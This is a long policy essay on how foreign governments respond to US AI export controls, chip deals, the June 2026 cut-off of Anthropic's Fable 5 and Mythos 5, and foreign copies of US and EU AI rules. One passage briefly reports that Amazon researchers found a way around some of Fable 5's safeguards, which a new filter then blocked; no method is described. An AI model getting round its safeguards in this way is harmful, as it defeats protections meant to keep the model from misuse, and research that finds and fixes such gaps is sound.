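The rule was meant to stop China from obtaining American computing power through other countries, but it also divided the European Union, placing ten members in the top tier and 17, including Poland, Greece and Portugal, in the middle tier. The European Commission objected the day the White House announced the rule, arguing that selling chips to the whole Union was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

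These tiers reflected how much the United States trusted other states, which had little to do with how much their people trusted the United States. Of the six places where more people still liked the United States than liked China in 2026, only Japan and South Korea had been in the top tier, while Israel, Poland, India and the Philippines had been in the middle one. Falling trust in Trump's America also cannot explain the protests, because they began under Biden.

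The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. Middle-tier states therefore never had to decide whether to accept the limits or look for other suppliers. But they saw one president set limits on their access to chips and the next withdraw them within four months. Even a buyer who welcomed the withdrawal would have reason to worry about further changes when planning a data centre.

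### Chips and tariffs in exchange for cooperation

The Trump administration has since preferred to bargain with one country at a time. It announced its biggest chip deals in the Gulf in May 2025, including plans for an enormous data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

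G42 began removing Chinese equipment in 2023, well before the agreement, to protect its access to American technology. The Gulf governments want American chips and can pay for them, which is enough to explain their cooperation whether or not they trust the United States. Cooperating also leaves them dependent on later licences. The UAE's largest AI project needs repeated American approval, although an Emirati official spoke of "strategic autonomy". The rules for such projects are still changing. By November 2026, the Commerce Department had closed a loophole that let restricted countries use AI chips in foreign data centres, though IO+ reports that some exemptions remain.

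American officials worried that companies were sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia, and in July 2025 the Malaysian government began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips. In a trade agreement that October, Malaysia promised to work towards aligning with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them, and in return the United States exempted some Malaysian goods from its tariffs.

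Malaysia entered the agreement despite its public's hostility to the United States, and it still joined WAICO the following July. The best measure of whether Malaysia keeps its promise is how many suspicious shipments its customs officers stop.

### The cable about Chinese models

Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a State Department cable of 24 April 2026 that told American diplomats around the world to warn their host governments about Chinese AI models. The cable accused Chinese companies of distillation without permission, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a more expensive one. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and said that such models don't match the full performance of the originals and have had their security protections removed.

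The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations groundless. No other government is known to have answered the cable publicly or changed its rules because of it. Many Western and some Asian governments had already banned their officials from using DeepSeek, but they cited data privacy, so those bans do not show that anyone accepted the American argument about theft. The cable made no threat, though its stated purpose was partly to prepare for "potential follow-up", so a government that ignored it would lose nothing, at least for now. The United States also cannot easily withhold an open-weight Chinese model the way it can an Nvidia chip.

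### Compliance without consent

A government consents to a control if it would keep the control even without an American penalty or reward. By that standard, the Netherlands and Japan probably consent to some of their controls, since both cite their own security reasons and have kept the rules. Britain's ban on Huawei looks more like compliance with American pressure, at least in its timing. Malaysia's promise came with tariff relief, so it is hard to say how much of the promise Malaysia would keep without that relief.

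A government or company that complies unwillingly has a reason to look for substitutes. In 2020 the NCSC predicted that global companies might build supply chains independent of the United States to protect themselves from future sanctions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, 2024) argues that the controls encourage China to develop its own tools and buy more from third countries. Dutch legislators similarly argued that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (*Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, The Hague Insider, 2026).

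Huawei provides some of the clearest evidence for this effect. After the United States put it on the Entity List in 2019, Huawei replaced many American components with its own designs, and British inspectors were examining the modified products by December. The 2020 rule then cut off those replacements, but Huawei now makes AI chips again. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips and previewed it on the same day as the State Department's cable. American sales of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, though these figures exclude what American companies sold through other countries.

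However, China planned to replace foreign chips long before the controls. Its national policy of 2014 aimed for leadership across the whole chip industry by 2030, so it would have developed some of these substitutes anyway. American sales may also have fallen because Chinese factories bought from ASML or Tokyo Electron instead. According to IO+, two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. This suggests that they expect a cut-off but can't yet make comparable machines. Without ASML's maintenance, the output of Chinese factories would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months.

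Outside China there is even less sign that countries are replacing American chips. Four years after the NCSC's prediction, CSIS wrote that even a Chinese machine built entirely with Chinese chips would still depend on American equipment somewhere in its production. No ally has a nearly complete supply chain of its own. The Dutch and Japanese governments have more leverage than most because the United States also needs their countries' chipmaking equipment, but a country that only buys chips has few ways to act on its distrust other than stockpiling, spreading its orders or subsidising a local industry that may take decades to mature. Software is easier to replace, and the United States gave foreign customers a reason to replace it in June 2026, when its export controls on Anthropic's newest models cut off foreign users.

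## The June 2026 order that took two American models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two of the world's most capable AI models, with no warning and no exception for allies. Foreign governments had no say in the timing, and they all learned at once that the United States could cut off their users. That makes the order the nearest thing to a natural experiment on distrust of American AI. If fear of a cut-off drives governments away from American systems, some should have started to leave afterwards. The experiment is flawed because every country lost access at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and because European governments were already trying to rely less on American technology.

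### From the letter to the return of the models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for finding and fixing software flaws. According to Fortune (2026), institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access to Mythos through the project.

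Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. He ordered it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

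The two models came back by different routes:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Still offline | Lutnick exempts a list of "trusted partners", and some US organisations regain access |
| 30 June | Licence requirement ends | Licence requirement ends |
| 1 July | Back on sale worldwide | Anthropic reports that access is restored |

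The government may have stayed involved in access to Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. When Lutnick exempted the first partners, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). His letter of 30 June ended the requirement for both models, Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company was still coordinating with the government on access for its other American and international partners. Anthropic's update the next day did not specify which foreign partners had regained access.

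The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic considered the finding minor because weaker models on sale to the public could do the same things. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

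### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export controls normally apply to things that move from one country to another. A customer in Paris who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but never receives the model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers that Lutnick cited. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows the Commerce Department to tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

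Mayer Brown says that treating access to a model as an export is novel. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

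The government would probably reply that access can leak the technology through distillation, the kind of copying the State Department complained about in its April cable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, but computers run object code, a version that people can hardly read. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code with a lot of work, yet the rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the chance of reconstruction does not make that an export, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make access one. The military intelligence rule also covers only a limited set of countries, whereas the order applied to Canadians and Danes as much as to Russians.

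Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June what evidence he had and who would decide when access could return (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick lifted the order a week later, before the lawsuit could resolve much.

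Lutnick had needed only a letter to cut off foreign users, and its weak legal basis did not help them while the lawyers argued.

### A quarrel with one company

Many Americans saw the order as part of a continuing feud between the government and Anthropic. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A senior Pentagon official called its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex". Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his own complaint is that the government had no trusted process for judging the danger. Amodei met Trump at the G7 summit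 in mid-June, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a threat to national security.

But Anthropic had also improved its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to new models, so a security motive would explain the order's end just as well. The government was also cautious with at least one of Anthropic's competitors. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another developer, at the government's request, released its newest models to only a small group of partners.

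Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, calls foreign customers "collateral damage" in the dispute and argues that the motive mattered less to European businesses than learning that a foreign government could cut them off without notice or appeal. A hospital that loses its software is harmed whatever the motive. A feud may even be a more worrying motive than security, because customers can follow security rules but can do little about a president's temper.

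What customers do next depends partly on what they think motivated the order. Those who blame a feud with Anthropic can switch to OpenAI or Google, but those who blame American policy towards foreigners need a supplier outside the United States or a model on their own machines. A move from Anthropic to another American company is therefore poor evidence that a customer distrusts the United States.

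### What foreign leaders and customers said

The European Commission objected within two days. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). The Commission had made the same argument against Biden's chip tiers in January 2025, so her remark isn't evidence of a new attitude towards the United States.

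The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset". Newsday (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but criticised their reaction as "strictly nationalist". Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron also argued nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment.

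The leaders got along well at the meeting. *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), based on interviews and readouts from five people who attended, reports little sign of the ban at the meeting and much agreement about keeping China at bay. It still describes the order as a source of tension between the United States and its allies. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models. Like Biden's tiers, it would have sorted foreigners by how far the United States trusted them.

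The British prime minister's office asked the White House for its own exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). British politicians complained that hospitals and researchers had lost access, but they drew different lessons. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed British regulators for putting safety ahead of building a competitive AI industry (Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

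Politicians who agree on little else called for European AI. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal of Macron's party alongside the nationalists Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders. Several of the French politicians who did so were running for president or considering it, and this was an easy position for them to take.

*South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026) reports that South Korean agencies and companies had only just joined Project Glasswing when they lost access. Japan's prime minister and South Korea's president both attended the working lunch on AI in Evian. In India, the order set off a debate about proposals to create a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees a year, roughly $5 billion, and to use open-source and Chinese models (The Next Web's *Anthropic’s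 model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*).

Businesses had more direct reasons to worry. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a cut-off seriously until that weekend. Some of the loudest warnings came from companies with something to sell. In *Our response to the US ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Australian legal AI company Isaacus points out that customers can run all its models on their own machines. Isaacus had offered this from the start, so the order gave it a better sales pitch for a product it already had.

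### What governments decided

The French government acted first. On 16 June, four days after the order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million of public investment in AI and said that the domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, would stop using software from the American company Palantir (Arab News' *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026)). The French company ChapsVision will replace Palantir. Lecornu named the American order as the trigger and said that France could not depend on the "goodwill" of partners who could cut off access, according to Großwald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction*.

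The DGSI's switch from Palantir to ChapsVision is the best evidence that the order changed what a government did, partly because the order had nothing to do with Palantir. France was evidently worried about American suppliers in general, not only Anthropic. But the DGSI had probably been preparing to leave Palantir before the order, which gave Lecornu a good week to announce the switch. An intelligence agency can hardly choose and test new software in four days, and Germany's domestic intelligence service had made the same switch some weeks earlier, according to Kurrant's *After The Fable 5 Cutoff, DGSI Drops Palantir For France's ChapsVision* (2026).

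Lecornu's package also included an AI assistant for about a million state employees. Großwald and Maddyness report that it will use models from Mistral, the leading French AI company, but The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* reports that the government had not specified a supplier. The government was already working with Mistral. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026), dated 24 April, describes a partnership to equip 10,000 civil servants with its chatbot, with the goal of eventually reaching all 5.7 million. The French armed forces had signed a framework agreement with Mistral in December 2025, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*.

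The funding runs until 2030, which is roughly €145 million a year if France spends it evenly. The head of France's main employers' federation welcomed it but thought it was too little compared with what competitors spend.

Much of what people credited to the order had started before it:

| Change | When | Planned before the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada and Germany form a "Sovereign Tech Alliance" | February 2026 | Yes |
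| Canada's Cohere buys the German AI company Aleph Alpha | April 2026 | Yes |
| German domestic intelligence chooses ChapsVision over Palantir | Weeks before the order | Yes |
| European Commission proposes its technological sovereignty package | 3 June | Yes |
| EU digital agreements with South Korea and Brazil | 10 and 11 June | Yes |
| French intelligence drops Palantir | 16 June | Probably in preparation |
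| French assistant for state employees | 16 June | Partly, as an extension of earlier work with Mistral |
| €655 million of French investment | 16 June | Unclear, though it fits a policy about two years old |
| Indian national AI fund | After 12 June | Only a proposal |

Tech Policy Press describes the Canadian, German, South Korean and Brazilian arrangements as ways of quietly routing around American technology. The last of them came one day before Lutnick's letter, so they were not a response to it, although they could easily be mistaken for one in a list of sovereignty agreements from mid-2026.

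The Commission's package shows how far Europe was prepared to go before the order. It includes a law meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, but only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. American companies could compete for the rest. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the proposal "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington. If the final law reserves far more than 10 percent, the order may have contributed, but if the share stays the same or falls, the June speeches did not change European procurement much.

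The decisions above all date from June or earlier, so they don't show what governments bought in the autumn. Public tenders take months, and contracts that the order prompted would mostly appear later, alongside contracts that governments would have signed anyway. At least some business with American companies continued, such as Kazakhtelecom's data centre agreement in October.

### Measuring a change in use

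Companies may have changed their behaviour less than their executives' remarks suggest. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 46 percent of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43 percent said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty. Warner told Birchall after the order that most executives he speaks to still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty.

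A researcher could check this with usage data, but not with the figures for June itself, because Americans lost the two models as well. It would be better to compare foreign and American customers after 1 July. Suppose, using invented numbers, that spending on American models rises between May and November by 20 percent among American customers and by 12 percent among foreign ones. If both groups had been growing at the same rate before, the gap of 8 points is a rough estimate of what the order cost American companies in foreign sales. In reality the growth rates probably differed, since Anthropic reported that its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. The researcher would also have to exclude customers in countries where a new rival product had just arrived.

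### Signing while the models were offline

While foreigners still had no access to Fable 5, the United States and 34 other governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement. On 25 June the European Union joined Pax Silica, eleven days after its spokesperson had complained of discrimination. Distrust may have had little effect on these governments, its effects may take time to appear, or the governments may have signed to regain access.

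The case for little effect starts with how little the statement asked of anyone. If the Greenland crisis did not stop Denmark from signing such a text, a quarrel over software was unlikely to stop others. The cut-off was also fairly mild. In the health ministry's calculation, the American model was worth an extra $100 million a year, so losing it for 18 days would cost

$100 million × 18 / 365 ≈ $4.9 million

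and less if an older American model could fill in. The ministry had feared a loss of $1 billion. Even if it expected an outage like this every year, it should keep the American model. However, it might also conclude that a longer cut-off was more likely than it had thought, and start paying for a fallback.

There is good evidence that governments wanted access. Macron pleaded for it, Britain asked for an exemption, and the Commission was in talks with the White House when the EU joined the coalition. It is less clear that they thought signing would help. Britain, Japan and South Korea had belonged to Pax Silica since December, and their membership had not protected them on 12 June. The EU had probably also begun preparing to join before the order, since it rarely acts within two weeks. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, whether or not their governments had signed. Governments could not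 have known that in advance, and some may have thought signing was an easy way to stay on a list of trusted partners.

The slow reading fits France best. France hedged by asking the United States for access while funding replacements for American suppliers. Macron made the request in the same week that Lecornu committed the money, and he presented the funding as insurance in case cooperation broke down. France also had Mistral and ChapsVision to turn to. Equally distrustful governments without such companies might have to use a Chinese model or wait a few years for an alternative. Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (2026), a note by France's advisory council on AI, remarks that the American government's idea of digital sovereignty closely resembles the Chinese one, in which the state asserts control, so moving to a Chinese hosted service would not remove the risk.

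Those who think the order's effects will appear slowly can always ask for more time, so they should at least say where they expect to see them first. Government contracts up for renewal in 2027 and 2028 are a reasonable place to look, especially in countries that lost Mythos 5 and have a domestic alternative. If those governments renew with American suppliers and do not pay for fallbacks, it will be hard to argue that the order changed much.

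## Whose laws, standards and safety tests other states adopt

Government contracts take years to come up for renewal, but many governments have already written laws, guidance and tests for AI, which give some idea of whose lead they follow. Copying a rule is a bigger commitment than signing a declaration, but it doesn't require much trust, because the copied text keeps working even if the country that wrote it changes its policy or its president.

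### NIST's framework and its foreign counterparts

The AI Risk Management Framework from the American agency NIST has four functions: govern (decide who is responsible for AI risks), map (work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), measure (test and track those risks) and manage (deal with the worst of them). A hospital considering an AI system to read X-rays might put a senior doctor in charge, identify which patients a missed tumour would harm, check how often the system misses tumours in patients like its own, and then decide whether to use it. The framework sets no pass mark, and NIST does not inspect the organisations that use it.

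Singapore, Japan and South Korea have guidance of their own, which crosswalks link to the framework. A crosswalk is a document that lists the matching parts of two texts. One that NIST publishes, for instance, matches the "govern" function with clauses on leadership, resources and consultation in ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risks. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists these for national guidance in Asia:

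| Foreign text | Date of crosswalk | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's AI Verify testing framework | October 2023 | NIST |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business (terms) | April 2024 | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business (concepts) | September 2024 | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| South Korea's guidebook for trustworthy AI | December 2024 | South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association |
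| AI Verify again, matched to NIST's guidance on generative AI | May 2025 | Singapore's media and technology regulator |

Crosswalks mostly save companies work. A Singaporean firm that has used AI Verify can show an American customer how its tests correspond to the NIST framework, instead of starting again. A crosswalk does not show that a government copied the American text. NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares the main concepts in the framework with those in the Japanese guidelines, but Japan could have written its guidelines without the framework.

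Only one of the five crosswalks, Singapore's second, dates from after Trump's return to office. Singapore's regulator supplied it four months into his term, so it evidently still thought the American text was worth the effort. The lack of newer crosswalks doesn't show that governments lost interest, because those most likely to write one had already done so.

A government that distrusts the White House has little reason to avoid NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, because it is free and voluntary. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, but foreign agencies can keep using the 2023 version.

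### The network of safety institutes

Working with American testers requires a continuing relationship, so distrust should affect it more. In November 2024, government bodies that test AI models met in San Francisco and founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), they promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

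In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the network's American member, the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the additional job of resisting foreign regulation that he considered burdensome to American companies. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The Trump administration's dislike of the word "safety" may also have contributed, but Britain had already renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, before the US renamed its institute.

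All ten members were still listed when the network met in Seoul in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They had just completed their first joint guidance, which advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making different tests comparable and finding out how much a model can do. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, so the other nine members were still willing to use American technical work as a starting point more than a year into Trump's second term.

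Some signs suggest the network could manage without American leadership. Britain took over as coordinator in December 2025, and the Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes each wrote a paper on an open question in evaluation. This looks more like an ordinary division of labour than a plan to work around the United States, though the arrangement would be useful if the Americans stopped taking part.

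Members also give up little by staying. They exchange methods, and few of them have the power to act on what they find. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined rules in twenty places that regulate AI but have no leading developer of their own, and found that almost every evaluation body there lacks that power.

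A foreign institute also has a practical reason to stay on good terms with CAISI, because CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But CAISI's influence within the US government is uncertain. Tanner and colleagues point out that Trump's executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the government's early access to models and gave NIST only a consultative role. A partner that fully trusted CAISI's scientists could still doubt that they would have much say.

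### How countries make international standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) produce most of the world's technical standards. Their members are national standards bodies. The American body is private, and the Chinese one is part of the government. Members send experts to working groups, which draft a standard and revise it until most participants agree. The national bodies then vote, with one vote per country. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Neither the United States nor China can therefore pass or block a standard alone, but the EU's 27 members have considerable weight when they agree.

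The two organisations develop AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. According to ISO, the American standards body has provided the secretariat, which organises the subcommittee's work, since SC 42 was created in 2017 or later. ISO also says the present chair will serve until the end of 2027. The United States has kept this position despite American distrust of global governance.

The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, used more than two decades of records to compare countries' participation in ISO and IEC in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024). China had become the most active participant, and its leadership positions in technical committees had increased five- to 17-fold. American engagement and leadership had levelled off or fallen. European countries held more positions than their innovation output would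 predict, whereas China's rise mostly reflected its growing economy and innovation. The Centre found no sign yet that any country had captured the organisations.

We can't tell from these figures whether distrust has changed anything, because they cover every subject from shipping containers to software and end before Trump's second term. The Centre also recommends that standards bodies publish more about votes and proposals. Without such records, outsiders can't check whether, for example, the Canadian body opposes American drafts on AI more often than it did in 2023.

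China intends to increase its influence over AI standards. SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports that China plans to submit more proposals to SC 42, take leadership roles and turn Chinese standards into international ones. According to SESEC, 29 of the more than 100 delegates at a meeting of SC 42's parent committee in Chengdu in November 2025 were Chinese. China also secured a new study group, led by a Chinese expert, on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. But host countries usually send large delegations, and a new study group is far from producing a standard that other countries use.

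The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose voting members are governments, so foreign ministries can influence its standards more directly than ISO's. One of its study groups works on AI benchmarks, and the ITU held a workshop on them in Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies' standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law or a customer demands them.

### Copies of the EU AI Act

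The EU AI Act bans eight practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, policing and border control. Systems such as chatbots only have to meet transparency rules, and most other AI has no special duties. Separate rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) sets the Act beside the South Korean and Japanese laws article by article. Adding Brazil and Vietnam gives this picture:

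| | Risk classes | Banned uses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Prohibited, high, limited, minimal | Eight practices | Partly in force, with high-risk duties due in December 2027 |
| South Korea | "High-impact" AI, plus rules for generative AI and very large models | None | In force since 22 January 2026, with no fines for the first year |
| Brazil | "Excessive" and "high" | "Excessive" risks | Passed the Senate in December 2024, still before the Chamber of Deputies in August 2026 |
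| Vietnam | High, medium, low | Broad, including deceptive deepfakes | In force since 1 March 2026, with more time for existing systems |
| Japan | None | None | Passed in 2025, with no penalties |

South Korea's AI Basic Act adopts the European idea of stricter duties for riskier uses. Companies that provide high-impact AI must manage its risks, plan how to explain its results, keep documents and ensure that people supervise it. Andrews, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, sees European influence in several of these duties. But the Korean act leaves out Europe's bans and sets much lower fines. Its largest fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, while the European maximum is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million in Europe.

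The South Korean ministry in charge has also promised companies a year without fines, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The ministry wants an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", in the words of documents quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That phrase slightly overstates the relief, since the duties already apply. The ministry can inspect companies and suspend services it considers dangerous, as AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* explains.

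Part of the South Korean law resembles American policy. Its safety rules for very large models start at 10^26 computing operations during training, the threshold used in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in a 2025 Californian law. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, so South Korea seems to have kept an American threshold that the US federal government had dropped, though it may have chosen a high one to spare its own companies from the rules.

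Brazil's bill follows the EU more closely in banning some uses of AI and regulating others as high-risk, two categories described in *Brazilian Senate approves AI framework bill*, by the electronics industry association Abinee. The Senate weakened the bill before passing it. Data Privacy Brasil, a group that criticised the changes, reports that the senator in charge removed protections for workers at the request of the National Confederation of Industries.

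Brazil's Chamber of Deputies planned to vote on the AI bill on 27 May 2026 but did not. *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire, attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote would have to wait until after the elections. Meanwhile, Brazilian regulators have written rules for their own fields. The medical council, for example, forbids AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients.

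Vietnam's AI law, passed by the National Assembly on 10 December 2025, is perhaps the most revealing case. The law firm Baker McKenzie calls it "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect", meaning the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Companies must classify their own products by risk and notify the science ministry before deploying any that are medium or high-risk. Vietnamese officials had evidently looked at several foreign laws. *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) quotes one who said the law was safer than South Korea's and promoted development like Japan's.

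The Vietnamese government borrowed European categories but also made large changes, and it used the categories partly to strengthen its own control. Vietnam bans the use of AI to spread forged material that threatens national security or public order. Lawyers told Le that the bans are intentionally broad and give local authorities a lot of room for interpretation. The prime minister can revise the criteria for high-risk systems every year. Digital Watch's *Vietnam AI Law establishes comprehensive risk based governance framework* notes that the law emphasizes digital sovereignty more than the European law does.

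Japan chose a lighter law, the AI Promotion Act, which has no risk classes, bans or fines. It requires the government to write guidelines consistent with international standards, and the only sanction is bad publicity. The law may be stricter than it sounds. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", mainly because it affects whether they win contracts.

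### How much of the law is binding

Other states have accepted less of the EU AI Act than the number of laws resembling it suggests. Schwab and colleagues counted 382 provisions relevant to general-purpose AI across twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22 percent were in binding law. Outside the EU, only South Korea had placed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models on its own initiative, and no jurisdiction required a model's developer to report serious incidents. The EU was likely to score well because the categories came partly from its AI Act, but that doesn't explain why so few provisions elsewhere are binding.

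The EU may still affect companies in countries that never copy its law. The argument rests on data protection, where many companies rebuilt their systems to comply with European rules and then saw no point in keeping a weaker version for other markets. Christoph, a researcher whose objection Schwab and colleagues describe, argues that AI companies can sell the same model everywhere and just add paperwork for European customers. Iradukunda, another researcher, replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would be expensive. Both could be right, since the code covers only general-purpose models and binds only the companies that sign it. European rules may therefore make a leading chatbot safer in Brazil without improving a hiring program sold there.

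Some critics doubt that poorer countries should copy the Act. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) summarises their concern that European-style rules may not suit other societies and economies, or states with less capacity to enforce them. A country might reject the Act for these reasons even if it trusts the EU.

### Europe's delay and American pressure

The EU has given the critics some support by postponing its own rules. The Digital Omnibus, a package it finalised in the summer of 2026, delays the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. South Korea and Vietnam, which borrowed the idea of such duties from Europe, therefore put theirs into force first.

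Opponents of AI laws elsewhere can now cite Europe as a warning. Even before the EU finalised the delay, an American trade association that represents Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had pointed to the troubles of the European and South Korean laws to argue for more time in Vietnam. Vietnam's National Assembly still passed its law three weeks after the European Commission proposed the delay. In Brazil, TozziniFreire does not list the European delay among the reasons for the missed vote. The delay may have damaged the Act's reputation without yet changing any of these laws.

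Companies need detailed technical standards to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European standards bodies only recently approved the first one. This problem arose within the EU, but foreigners might still see the delay to the Act as a surrender to the United States, whose officials have attacked European digital rules since Vance's speech in Paris. We can't tell how much American pressure contributed to the delay.

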